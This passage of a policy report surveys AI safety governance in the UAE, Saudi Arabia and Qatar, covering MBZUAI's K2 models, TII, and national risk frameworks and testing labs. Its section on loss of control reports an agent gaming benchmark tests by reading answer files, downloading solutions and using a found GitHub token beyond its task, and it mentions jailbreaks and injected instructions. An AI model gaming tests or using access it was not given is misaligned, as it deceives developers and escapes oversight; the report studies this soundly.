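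It is unclear what safety tests TII ran on these models, and in particular whether anyone checked if they could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The launch publicity concentrated on accuracy, speed and size. AI is also only part of TII's work. The institute has ten research centres, in fields including cryptography, robotics, directed energy and quantum technology, according to an Amazon press release.

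Small models are less likely to be dangerous, but size is an imperfect guide because they improve quickly. In September 2025 MBZUAI's K2-Think, with 32 billion parameters, solved about 91% of the problems in the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition. Four months later Falcon H1R scored 88.1% on the same problems with less than a quarter of the parameters, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. Skill in mathematics doesn't imply skill in virology, but a laboratory that ruled out dangerous capabilities on size alone would have to keep lowering its limit.

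TII's framework is now almost two years late. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed TII among six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published one. The others were Mistral AI, Inflection AI and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI. TII seems not to have published a framework since, although it could have done so without attracting attention abroad.

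G42 published its safety framework on time without having a frontier model. TII could write one too, though it might argue that it has nothing to write about because the commitments concern frontier models and Falcon is well behind them. METR's *Published company policies* includes an example for developers in this position, called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI". TII could adapt it in a few pages, saying which dangers it would test for and what result would stop it from publishing a model's weights.

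TII's missing framework probably makes no difference for a dialect model, but it would matter if TII returned to training very large models, because the institute would then have to write its rules with a launch date approaching. The gap does not show that TII is hostile to safety, since Mistral has missed the same deadline. It is unclear what TII's leaders think about catastrophic risk.

### MBZUAI's K2 models

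MBZUAI is not among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, although it now develops what are probably the most capable models in the UAE.

MBZUAI's models come from its Institute of Foundation Models, which opened in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. In September 2025 the institute released K2-Think, which is built on Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. It trained its next model, the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, from scratch and turned it into a reasoning model, K2 Think V2, in January 2026. On 3 September 2026 it launched K2-Horizon, six models ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) described this as the largest fully open release in the history of AI.

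The largest K2-Horizon model is competitive with the leading open-weight models and not far behind some closed ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an AI agent does technical tasks in a live computer terminal, it passed 70.2% of its attempts. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives 80.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. The K2-Horizon model does worse on a benchmark of expert-level science, where it trails the open-weight GLM-5.2. These results suggest that the model's help with cyberattacks is a more immediate concern than its help with designing a pathogen, though neither benchmark measures these dangers directly.

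In Seoul, the UAE government recognised that it had a role in promoting outside evaluation of locally developed models that could pose severe risks. K2-Horizon is the Emirati model most likely to fit that description. MBZUAI launched it eighteen days before the UAE backed the Call for Control, which calls for mandatory testing before release.

### What the K2 safety tests measure

MBZUAI has published safety results or test designs for each of these models. The scores in the table come from different sets of tests, so they do not show a steady trend.

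| Model | Safety tests | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, September 2025 | 23 benchmarks, with 100 cases sampled from each | 75% overall; 47% on refusing to assist cyberattacks |
| K2-V2, December 2025 | 72 datasets, 14,700 cases | 86.4% overall; above 97% on biology and chemistry |
| K2 Think V2, January 2026 | Four broad areas | 98.2% on harmful content; 83% on data and infrastructure |
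| K2-Horizon, September 2026 | 88 chat tasks and 311 agent tasks | The team compared it with other open-weight models |

In most of these tests, a tester sends the model a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a scam or a weapon. Another AI system or a scoring rule then decides whether the answer was safe, and the model passes if it refuses.

A test for dangerous capabilities would instead measure what the model knows and can do, ideally after testers had removed its tendency to refuse. A model could fail every refusal test and be harmless because its advice was useless. The more important case for MBZUAI is a model that passes them all but is dangerous once somebody disables the refusals, since anyone can download and retrain the university's models.

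The K2-Think benchmarks give a rough idea of the university's priorities. Only one of the 23, on cyberattack assistance, deals mainly with a danger on the frontier agenda. Ten cover jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals and could lead to any kind of harm. Seven cover general harmful requests, a few of which may concern weapons. The other five cover unsafe conversations and leaks of personal data or the model's hidden instructions.

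The university published poor safety results for that first model. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported a safety score of 56% on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and a score of 43% against one jailbreak that tells the model to "do anything now". They acknowledged that the model was weak at recognising cyber and physical risks and promised to improve the public version. The weights were already available by then, so anyone with a copy could keep using the original.

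K2-V2 did better than K2-Think across 58 shared datasets. Its high scores on biology and chemistry seem the most relevant to catastrophic risk, but they may partly reflect excessive refusals. It scored only 11% on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and a model that refuses most questions containing an alarming word will also refuse most real requests for help with weapons. The university later said that K2 Think V2 had resolved the excessive refusals.

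MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) also reported that the model refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws). In the same evaluation, the university rated the risk for "data and infrastructure" as "Critical", and it released the model that day. That category covers privacy, personal information and physical safety, so the label is less alarming than it sounds. Still, a frontier safety framework would specify in advance what a developer must do when a model receives the worst rating, and it is unclear whether MBZUAI has such a rule.

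### Tests of agents and of local risks

The K2-Horizon tests are more ambitious. Every model answered the same 88 chat tasks, drawn from 65 existing datasets, which produced 16,458 scored answers per model. The team also gave K2-Horizon 311 tasks as an agent that could browse the web, write code and handle files in a sealed test environment. Some of these tasks were openly malicious, some hid hostile instructions in material the agent had to read, and others began with innocent requests and escalated over several rounds.

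This is closer to frontier safety than testing whether a chatbot will tell offensive jokes, because an agent that carries out malicious instructions could do real damage. But the tests still mainly measure whether the agent behaves well. It is unclear whether the university has also measured how much K2-Horizon could help a skilled attacker.

The team wrote four further tests for the UAE. One scores the model on refusing hostile requests about Emirati government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and critical infrastructure. Another scores it on giving balanced answers, rather than refusals, to leading questions about Emirati subjects. The remaining two test it on facts about public figures and the country's leadership, partly using a private collection of material about the leadership.

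These tests fill a gap, since a foreign developer is unlikely to know which requests are dangerous in Abu Dhabi. They also show that MBZUAI can build new evaluations when a subject matters to it. But most of the named subjects concern reputation, politics and accuracy. The exception is critical infrastructure, because an attack on the power grid could be catastrophic.

### The work closest to loss of control

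The most interesting K2 study for loss of control began as a check on a benchmark score. The K2 team was looking for reward hacking, where an AI system gets credit for a task without doing it in the intended way. The team had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that the largest K2-Horizon model had passed. It flagged 24 of them, or 4.8%. Counting those as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

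In eight cases the agent read the expected answer in the files used to set up the task. In four it downloaded the official solution or tests from the internet, and in two it made the tests pass without solving the problem. In one of these attempts, the agent accidentally deleted data it was supposed to recover. It then found an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, worked out which public benchmark the task came from and fetched the missing data from there.

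This agent used access it happened to have to get a result its developers did not want, which is a mild version of the behaviour that worried the signatories of the September Call. However, it was working in a test environment, nobody lost control of it, and its instructions may not have told it to stay off the internet. MBZUAI deserves credit for counting such cases and publishing examples.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) compares how often harmful material appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer. In one test the model had to guard a password, and it sometimes revealed the password in its reasoning before giving a correct final answer, so a check on the answer alone would have missed the leak.

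These are small parts of long reports about building better models. Without a comparable count of MBZUAI's other safety papers by topic, the K2 work is only a partial guide to the university's research. Its academics may be studying interpretability (how models work internally) or alignment in projects unrelated to K2.

### What Eric Xing has said about existential risk

Eric Xing, the university's president, also founded the Institute of Foundation Models, so his views probably influence what the institute tests. Less than two weeks after the warning at the Bletchley summit, Xing (2023), in *The RenAIssance*, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "akin to science fiction" and compared believers to people who see a bicycle getting faster and conclude that it will eventually fly. He argued that each step from ChatGPT to a superintelligence that turns on humanity would need a scientific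 breakthrough, and that such breakthroughs were probably impossible.

He also suspected the motives behind regulation. He thought the proposed rules would undermine open-source developers and protect the profits of large technology companies. The worry is reasonable for some rules, because a small laboratory may be unable to afford tests that Google can easily pay for, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary. Xing's institute also has an interest here, as one of the open-source developers that such rules might restrict.

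Xing's best argument was that AI is mostly digital, so people have many chances to check what it is doing before it affects the physical world. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but it fits K2-Horizon less well, because MBZUAI designed it to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The agent that looked for answers on GitHub did so in the middle of a task. K2-Horizon still uses the transformer, the basic design behind ChatGPT, so AI has gained a good deal of independence without the new paradigm that Xing thought more general intelligence would need. This weakens his case for dismissing loss of control, though it is not evidence that AI will wipe out humanity.

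Xing does worry about some dangers. In MBZUAI's undated interview *The head of Abu Dhabi's AI university*, he complained that researchers were making models bigger "before we even understood the smaller ones". He believed that trusting powerful systems without knowing how they worked could end in disaster, such as a power plant accident caused by an AI system's bad recommendations. This worry about unreliable machines and careless operators leads naturally to research on interpretability and factual accuracy, and to publishing as much as possible about how models work.

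It is unclear whether he has changed his mind about existential risk since 2023. At the launch of K2-Horizon, he argued that technology as important as AI "should be built with the world, not kept from it".

### The dispute over open release

MBZUAI publishes more than most developers of open-weight models. With K2-Horizon, it released 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved at different points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. MBZUAI's *K2* (2025) described an earlier release as an attempt to counter secrecy in AI development.

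Access to the training data and checkpoints helps safety researchers in ways that weights alone do not. If an outsider found that K2-Horizon gives good advice about a dangerous virus, they could search the training data for the source of the knowledge, find the checkpoint at which the ability appeared, and test whether removing some of the data would have prevented it. With most models, they could only report the problem. Researchers without a large budget could also study how reward hacking develops during training. Few other models of this size allow such work.

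The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. If Anthropic or OpenAI finds that criminals are misusing a model, it can block their accounts or add a filter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that these safeguards are largely missing with open weights, and attackers can work on the bare model with few restrictions. MBZUAI's model card for K2 Think V2 makes users solely responsible for what they do with the model, which may protect the university from a lawsuit but would not stop an attack.

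Full openness makes the refusal scores even less reassuring. The K2-Horizon checkpoints come from every stage of training, including stages before the developers had finished shaping the model's behaviour. Somebody who wanted a less cautious model might not need to break the final version's safeguards, because they could download an earlier checkpoint that may refuse less often. The earlier checkpoint would usually be less capable, however. The largest model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 37.8% to 70.2% between the middle of training and release.

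### How much this matters for Falcon and K2

The risk from openly releasing the current Falcon models is probably very small. For K2-Horizon, the risk depends on how much it adds to the models attackers can already download. GLM-5.2 is also open-weight and beats K2-Horizon on both expert science and terminal tasks, so a malicious user would have little reason to choose K2-Horizon. By this argument, MBZUAI's release helped researchers a great deal while giving attackers almost nothing new.

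The argument is weaker as a general policy. If every developer justifies its release by pointing to the previous one, the capabilities of freely downloadable models will keep rising, and no single release will appear responsible. MBZUAI's largest model also grew from 70 billion to 375 billion parameters in under a year, so its models may not stay behind those of its rivals.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, shows what checking for severe risks would involve. It compares a model called Beam with twelve open models on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The tests include questions on molecular biology, virology and human pathogens. The developers concluded that Beam had a "Limited" effect in all four areas. They might be wrong, but outsiders can dispute their conclusion because they published it.

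MBZUAI could do something similar fairly cheaply. Trials with human volunteers are slow and expensive, but automated questions about biology and hacking would be a small addition to a suite that already scores more than 16,000 answers per model. The testers should first retrain the model to stop it refusing, as an attacker would. They would also need to finish before the launch, while the university could still decide to withhold the weights.

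## How do Saudi Arabia and Qatar describe the dangers of AI?

Saudi and Qatari officials mostly describe the dangers of AI as problems of privacy, fairness, deepfakes and unequal access. Saudi Arabia has come closer to addressing catastrophic risk at home. In 2026 SDAIA, its data and AI authority, published a national risk framework that includes a "Catastrophic" level of harm and lists loss of human control as a risk, though apparently not weapons. Qatar has concentrated on ethics. It launched a Global Alliance for AI Ethics at the UN in July 2026, but the Alliance has announced no work on frontier risk.

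Saudi Arabia and Qatar have their own priorities and are not simply following the UAE, whose AI minister has warned about rogue machines and whose leading AI company has published a frontier safety framework. SDAIA has written a procedure for Saudi organisations to follow, and Qatar wants non-Western traditions to have more influence over the world's rules for AI.

### Saudi Arabia's ethics principles

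SDAIA published its AI Ethics Principles in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. It wanted to limit AI's negative effects, help companies use the technology responsibly and protect people's privacy, according to Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*.

The principles sort AI systems by risk. Developers of systems that pose little or no risk don't have to comply, while developers of limited-risk or high-risk systems must comply and may face additional controls. SDAIA prohibits systems that pose "unacceptable" risk. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* gives the exploitation of children and danger to "the safety of lives" as examples of such risk.

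Read literally, the second example would cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. But these tiers work best for systems with one purpose. A general-purpose model might write emails, mark homework and explain virology, and nobody could place it in the right tier without testing what it can do. SDAIA provides self-assessment tools, so the developer would probably be the first to classify its own model. The ban's legal force is also doubtful, because Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

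### How the Saudi risk framework scores a catastrophe

The National AI Risk Management Framework is more relevant to frontier safety. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* says SDAIA published it in April 2026, while Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* dates its adoption to 14 July. The framework applies to every government body and private company in the kingdom and covers large language models as well as narrower systems.

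An organisation first describes its AI system and lists what could go wrong. It then scores each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, and multiplies the two scores. SDAIA reserves the top impact score, "Catastrophic", for threats to public safety, loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data. The organisation can respond by changing or stopping the system, adding safeguards, shifting some of the risk to an insurer or supplier, or accepting it. Finally, it decides whether to launch the system and monitors it afterwards.

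The table applies these rules to a harm with the top impact score.

| Chance of the harm in a year | Likelihood × impact | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 1 × 4 = 4 | Medium |
| 1–10% | 2 × 4 = 8 | High |
| 10–50% | 3 × 4 = 12 | High |
| 50% or more | 4 × 4 = 16 | Catastrophic |

A harm therefore gets the worst overall rating only if it is both catastrophic and more likely than not to happen within a year. If a model had a 0.9% chance each year of helping somebody cause a mass-casualty attack, the risk would be rated "Medium", even though the chance of such an attack within ten years would be almost 9%.

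SDAIA's risk rating could put a small chance of mass death in the same "Medium" band as the risks of a memo-writing tool. In SDAIA's own worked example, staff at a government agency use a language model to draft memos and meeting summaries, with a person checking everything and no classified material involved. Gowling WLG reports that this example produces eight risks, all rated "Medium".

Many companies use this kind of scoring, and it works reasonably well for ordinary failures such as data leaks or biased hiring software. Managers can also stop a system whatever its score. But scoring works poorly for rare disasters, because the scale limits how much worse a catastrophe can count than a nuisance. Managers also have to estimate the yearly probability of something that has never happened. The capability thresholds in G42's framework avoid part of this problem, because testers check whether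 a model could help a beginner make a weapon, without having to guess how often somebody will try.

SDAIA's framework also has no benchmarks or rules for testing models, so a Saudi developer could follow every step without testing its model's knowledge of biology.

### Loss of control and weapons in the Saudi framework

SDAIA sorts AI risks into seven categories. It puts "loss of human control" under human-machine interaction, alongside over-reliance and excessive trust. The phrase therefore probably refers to people deferring to a machine too readily, such as a doctor who stops questioning a diagnostic program, rather than to a system that nobody can shut down.

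A different category, on safety and limitations, is closer to the frontier safety meaning. It includes systems that do things they were not meant to do, and risks from several systems working together. It would cover an AI agent that got around its restrictions, but also a chatbot that gave a wrong answer about bus times.

SDAIA seems to understand why advanced models are hard to predict. When it launched its risk framework, it said that AI risks may emerge unexpectedly and be difficult to explain or reproduce, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*. Gowling WLG adds that SDAIA recognises in the framework that large models can show unexpected new abilities. Such abilities are one of the main reasons frontier safety researchers want to test models before release.

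Saudi Arabia's category for harmful use covers disinformation, spying, fraud and cyberattacks. It apparently leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which is surprising because the kingdom had signed a statement in Seoul two years earlier that singled them out. The omission is more noticeable because the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has very similar categories and groups cyberattacks with "weapons development or use and mass harm".

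SDAIA reviewed international frameworks before writing its own, but it is unclear whether MIT's was one of them. The law firm may also have shortened the list of misuses. The Arabic daily Okaz lists a rather different set of seven risk types, beginning with data protection, cybersecurity and fairness. These overlap heavily with the framework's ethical principles, so the newspaper may have confused the two.

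Even with these weaknesses, the framework is better evidence of concern than a summit signature, because SDAIA addressed it to Saudi organisations and has tried to get them to use it. In 2026, SDAIA brought more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private bodies to a forum on the framework, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The evidence would be stronger if one of those bodies had since stopped or delayed an AI system because of its score under the framework.

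The Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* defines agentic AI (systems that act on their own) and generative AI. It is unclear whether the authority is concerned only with attacks on these systems or also with attacks the systems might carry out themselves.

### What Saudi officials, Humain and researchers say

Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, SDAIA's president, said little about severe risk at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. He came somewhat closer to the subject when he met Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digitalisation minister, at Bletchley. According to Arab News, they discussed managing advanced AI "within a framework of international controls", but neither appears to have specified what the controls should cover.

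Saudi newspapers wrote less about catastrophe after the Seoul summit than after Bletchley. In 2023 Arab News mentioned AI's "potentially catastrophic risks" for humanity. Saudi Gazette's report on the Seoul ministers' statement highlighted better public services, support for small companies, and help with climate change and food security. It summarized the passages on chemical and biological weapons and on models that evade human oversight only as "significant risks". Both newspapers publish in English, so they are a limited guide to what most Saudis read.

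SDAIA also organises the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, and the kingdom has a UNESCO-linked centre for AI research and ethics. It is unclear whether either has given much attention to catastrophic risk. SDAIA's wider work with UNESCO aims to raise awareness of AI ethics and advise on policy in line with UNESCO's recommendations, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics*. If the centre has the same aims, it is more likely to employ experts on fairness than people who can test a model for dangerous abilities.

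Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, was not among the twenty companies that had made the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but it was not founded until a year after that summit. It is unclear whether Humain has published a safety framework, or what its chief executive, Tareq Amin, thinks about catastrophic risk.

The national framework applies to private organisations in Saudi Arabia, including Humain. SDAIA expects developers to manage risk as they design, train and test their models, so Humain should already have a list of what could go wrong with each one. Publishing a summary of that list for its most capable model would take little work and would show whether anyone at the company had considered weapons or cyberattacks.

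The best-known sceptic among Saudi-based researchers is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer who became head of the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in 2021. He has argued for years that people exaggerate the danger of AI wiping out humanity, partly because he expects very intelligent machines to be more interested in each other than in us. However, a machine could do a great deal of damage without taking any interest in its victims. Schmidhuber does not speak for SDAIA or for KAUST's other researchers.

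### Qatar's strategy and its humanitarian charter

Qatar's communications minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, told the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 that his priorities included narrowing the gaps between countries in computing power, data and talent, and making their rules work together. He also wanted human rights and "meaningful human oversight" to remain central to public trust in AI, according to Qatar News Agency's *Qatar Announces Launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics*.

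Al Mannai linked human oversight to rights and trust, so he probably meant that a person should review important decisions about other people, such as whether they receive a loan or a visa. The term could also include the power to shut down a model that resists its operators.

He said Qatar was following its National AI Strategy and its long-term development plan by investing in infrastructure, computing capacity, research and regulation. Albous and colleagues studied that strategy and five others, and found that Gulf governments preferred ethical principles to binding rules. Qatar has also issued AI guidelines, and its cybersecurity agency works on AI. It is unclear whether the guidelines or the agency's work covers dangerous capabilities in AI models.

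Qatar's most recent initiative is narrower. On 5 December 2026, Mariam bint Ali bin Nasser Al Misnad, the minister of state for international cooperation, launched an ethical charter with minimum standards for using AI in humanitarian work, the Qatari newspaper Al-Arab reported. This is a sensible subject for a country that finances a lot of aid. An aid agency that used AI to decide which families received food could do serious harm if the system made mistakes or leaked refugees' details. But the charter would not help anyone find out whether a new model could design a pathogen.

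### The Global Alliance for AI Ethics

Al Mannai announced the Alliance in his Geneva speech. Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha runs it, under the patronage of Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, the emir's mother, according to Al-Arab. The Alliance's co-chair, Mohammed Ghaly, directs the university's research centre on Islamic legislation and ethics.

The founders mainly complain that Western countries dominate the discussion of AI ethics. Ghaly said this had left major non-Western civilisations "digitally marginalized", according to Qatar News Agency's *HBKU*. The UN has similarly said that countries with advanced AI industries wrote most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences had the least say.

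The Alliance has two main projects. The Global AI Ethics Observatory is to audit AI systems independently, score them on ethics and compare them. The Global Heritage AI Project is to digitise neglected cultural and scholarly archives, as well as material in Arabic and other languages for which developers have relatively little data.

The Alliance does not seem to have announced any member states or AI companies. It had appointed an advisory board by its launch, and the board met UN-nominated experts in Geneva at a roundtable supported by the UN's digital technology office. The Alliance then invited universities, civil society groups and policymakers to join. It may have signed up many members since, but at its launch it was closer to a university programme with strong political backing than to an alliance of governments.

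The Alliance does not list frontier risk among its stated aims. Al-Arab's report on the launch mentions preventing "killer robots" as a goal of the UN dialogue, not of the Alliance. The Alliance's founders want to move the debate away from a "prohibition-focused model" towards one that enables innovation. That could make them uncomfortable allies for people who want governments to block the most dangerous models.

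Mohammed Saeed Al Saqtri, a technology and cybersecurity expert quoted in *GAAIE*, an analysis by the state-run Qatar News Agency, went a little further. He wanted companies to assess risks before launching AI systems and countries to recognise each other's safety checks, as they do in civil aviation. His four priorities were AI-written malware and cyberattacks, deepfakes, data protection, and transparency. He did not list biological weapons or loss of control, and he does not appear to hold a post in the Alliance.

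The Observatory could still become useful for frontier safety. Its auditors plan to publish comparisons and will need people who can question AI systems methodically. They could check whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English also refuses in Arabic, Urdu or Swahili. Western laboratories often neglect these languages, so the tests would produce new results and fit the Alliance's interest in neglected languages. To prevent a dangerous launch, the auditors would need access to models before release, but they could begin with models that anyone can download.

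### Ethics and access before catastrophe

All three Gulf states give high priority to access to AI. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, warned at the same Geneva meeting that AI could become "tyrannical". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* interpreted this mainly as a warning about a few countries and companies holding too much technological power, which is close to Qatar's complaint. The UAE differs more clearly in going beyond this concern, particularly by supporting the September 2026 Call for Control.

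There is a good argument for the Saudi and Qatari priorities. Neither country is known to train frontier models. Officials in Riyadh or Doha can't make an American company test its next model, but they have power over a local hospital that buys a diagnostic program trained mostly on European patients, or a ministry that leaks citizens' data through a chatbot. These harms are already happening, and a small group of officials can act on them. Governments that are short of AI specialists could reasonably leave testing models for pathogen risks to the laboratories and safety institutes that already do it.

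People in both countries would still suffer from a catastrophe that began elsewhere. Saudi Arabia has an unusually strong reason to worry about an engineered pathogen, because more than a million pilgrims gather in and around Mecca every year for the hajj and then fly home to almost every country. But being exposed to a danger doesn't make a country able to reduce it, so this is mainly an argument for better disease surveillance and supporting other countries' tests.

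Hosting large computing clusters gives a government more influence. Humain's target for 2030 is more than six times the data centre capacity that the whole kingdom had early in 2026. A customer could use part of that capacity to train a very capable model or to run thousands of copies of one. Saudi guards would then protect the model weights from theft, and Saudi engineers would control the electricity. If a customer's AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems, data centre staff would need to know whom to call and whether they had the authority to cut the power.

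SDAIA's framework includes a procedure for reporting and escalating incidents, but it seems designed for organisations that build or use AI themselves. It is unclear whether Humain would have to apply it to a tenant's model.

In defense of the Saudi approach, the largest tenants would probably rent the same computing power elsewhere if Riyadh turned them away, so hosting them may add little to the total risk. But whichever country hosts the cluster still needs an emergency plan, because it will have access to the off switch.

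Putting ethics first was reasonable for both countries in 2023. It still is for Qatar, but it is becoming harder to defend for Saudi Arabia, whose known domestic computing plans are much larger. The kingdom could hire ten people who can test models and plan for emergencies without giving up its work on privacy or fairness, and their salaries would be a tiny fraction of what Aramco is investing in Humain.

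Qatar has more influence abroad, through its sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. The fund could ask for safety test results before buying a stake in any AI developer. Qatar would need only an adviser who could judge the quality of the tests, not its own frontier model or testing laboratory.

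## What can Gulf governments test or forbid at home?

None of the three states has a known law that would let it halt the training of a dangerous AI model or order a company to withdraw one. The UAE has the most to build on, with a laboratory that tests AI systems for security flaws and, since June 2026, a federal authority for AI. Neither is known to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Gulf rulers could probably stop a model without a law, because they control the main local developers and the data centres' electricity, but they might not learn of the danger in time.

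| Question | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a binding law on advanced AI? | No | No | No, but a legislative committee is studying the idea |
| Can a public body test models? | Yes, for security flaws | None known | None known |
| Must companies report serious incidents? | A security policy covers reporting, but its reach is unclear | A risk framework covers it, apparently as guidance | No known duty |
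| Can the state stop training or deployment? | No specific legal power known | No specific legal power known | No specific legal power known |

### The UAE's charter and new federal authority

In June 2024 the UAE issued a charter on developing and using AI, which Managing IP's *AI regulation in the UAE* describes as non-binding. According to the Directors' Institute, the charter still affects which AI tools government buyers approve. It therefore has some influence over a company that sells chatbots to ministries, but very little over one that publishes its model weights for free.

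The UAE had no standalone federal law on AI in mid-2026, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*. Older laws still apply, including the Cybercrime Law and the Penal Code. A prosecutor could use them against someone who attacked a bank with an AI model, but they do little to reveal beforehand that the model makes such attacks easy. In May 2026, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* listed no forthcoming AI legislation, though it mentioned a government plan to use AI to draft laws, which may eventually include rules on AI. On 1 October, Nidal Al Tunaiji, a columnist for the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, still described AI legislation as something the UAE had an opportunity to build.

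The main change came on 14 June 2026, when the UAE announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data. It merges the government's AI office, the digital-government arm of the telecommunications regulator, and a data office that never fully operated, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The AI minister, Omar Al Olama, leads the authority and can now propose laws and set standards from a much larger organisation. This strengthens his position, which had mostly involved coordination and diplomacy.

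The authority probably cannot restrain Abu Dhabi's developers. Its compliance work covers federal bodies, whereas G42 is a company and TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. Al Tamimi & Company also found it unclear whether the authority would have any rulemaking, supervisory or enforcement powers. The emirate's own AI council is better placed to give G42 and TII orders. AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up council to regulate AI* (2024) presented the council's creation as part of an effort to regulate the technology, but it is unclear whether the council has issued a binding rule on a model.

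### What the UAE's laboratory tests

The UAE Cyber Security Council oversees the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which it set up with Cisco and the software company Open Innovation AI. Open Innovation AI (2026) announced the lab on 5 May. The lab checks whether attackers can trick a system with hidden instructions, get around its refusals or extract private data. It also checks whether anyone has tampered with the model weights and evaluates the risks of agents that use tools. Systems that pass get a national certification mark, according to TradeArabia's *UAE sets up National AI Test and Validation Lab*.

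Of the lab's tests, those for agents are the closest to frontier safety work. They might catch behaviour like that of MBZUAI's K2-Horizon agent, which found an access token during a test and used it to fetch missing data from the internet. But the lab's published list of tests does not cover biological or chemical weapons, or how much a model would help a skilled hacker attack others. The tests mostly protect the organisations that use AI, while a frontier evaluator must also consider everyone a model could harm.

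The lab's planned scale also suggests that it is meant for automated checks of agents rather than in-depth tests of frontier models. Open Innovation AI's chief executive, Abed Benaichouche, expects it to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year. At 100,000 a year, the lab would analyse more than 270 a day, so software would have to do nearly all the work. That is sensible for checking customer-service agents before a bank uses them, but a serious test of one frontier model needs specialists who spend days or weeks trying to draw out its most dangerous abilities.

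The lab is open to UAE developers that want to show their models meet national requirements before launch. It is unclear whether any developer has to use it, whether a failed test would block a release, or whether G42, TII or MBZUAI has submitted a model. The government could make the lab much more relevant to catastrophic risk by adding a small team to test for biological and cyberattack risks, and by requiring the largest Emirati models to be tested there.

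### Who would hear about an incident?

The UAE Cyber Security Council's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* sets minimum security requirements for organisations that adopt AI. They include human oversight of critical decisions, real-time monitoring, a process for reporting and managing security incidents, and the ability to investigate a breach. The council's summary does not specify who must receive the reports, how quickly, or what happens to an organisation that fails to report an incident.

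The policy is also mainly about attacks on AI systems. The theft of a model's weights would clearly be a security incident, but if a model copied itself to another server during training, or gave a tester a workable recipe for a toxin, staff might treat it as a research finding and tell nobody outside the laboratory. A useful reporting duty would have to cover such cases, even when they caused no damage.

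The gap matters because the UAE has signed the September 2026 Call for Control, which asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents with each other, and the UAE can't share reports it doesn't receive.

In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA's risk framework includes a procedure for reporting and escalating incidents, but the framework seems to be advisory. Its purpose is "to guide" government and private bodies, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026) similarly describes it as a way to help agencies and companies manage risk. SDAIA could still insist that a state company such as Humain follow it, and Humain would be unlikely to refuse.

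### Saudi Arabia's plan for data centres under foreign law

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under the legal control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, and the Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, said at Davos in January 2025 that the kingdom was preparing its own rules for them, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025).

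Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation on 14 April 2025. O'Connell points out in *KSA* that the draft mentions AI only in its title. But data centres under the law could host a foreign entity's applications and services as well as its data, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Those services could include running an AI model.

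The draft has three kinds of centre. A "Private Center" would host other countries' data and services, while an "Extended Center" or "Virtual Center" would let large AI and cloud companies serve customers around the world from Saudi Arabia (CST, 2025). The government had not enacted the draft by May 2026, according to CMS. Unless it has since, a model in a Saudi data centre is presumably subject to Saudi law, as any business there is.

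### Who would answer for a model in a data embassy?

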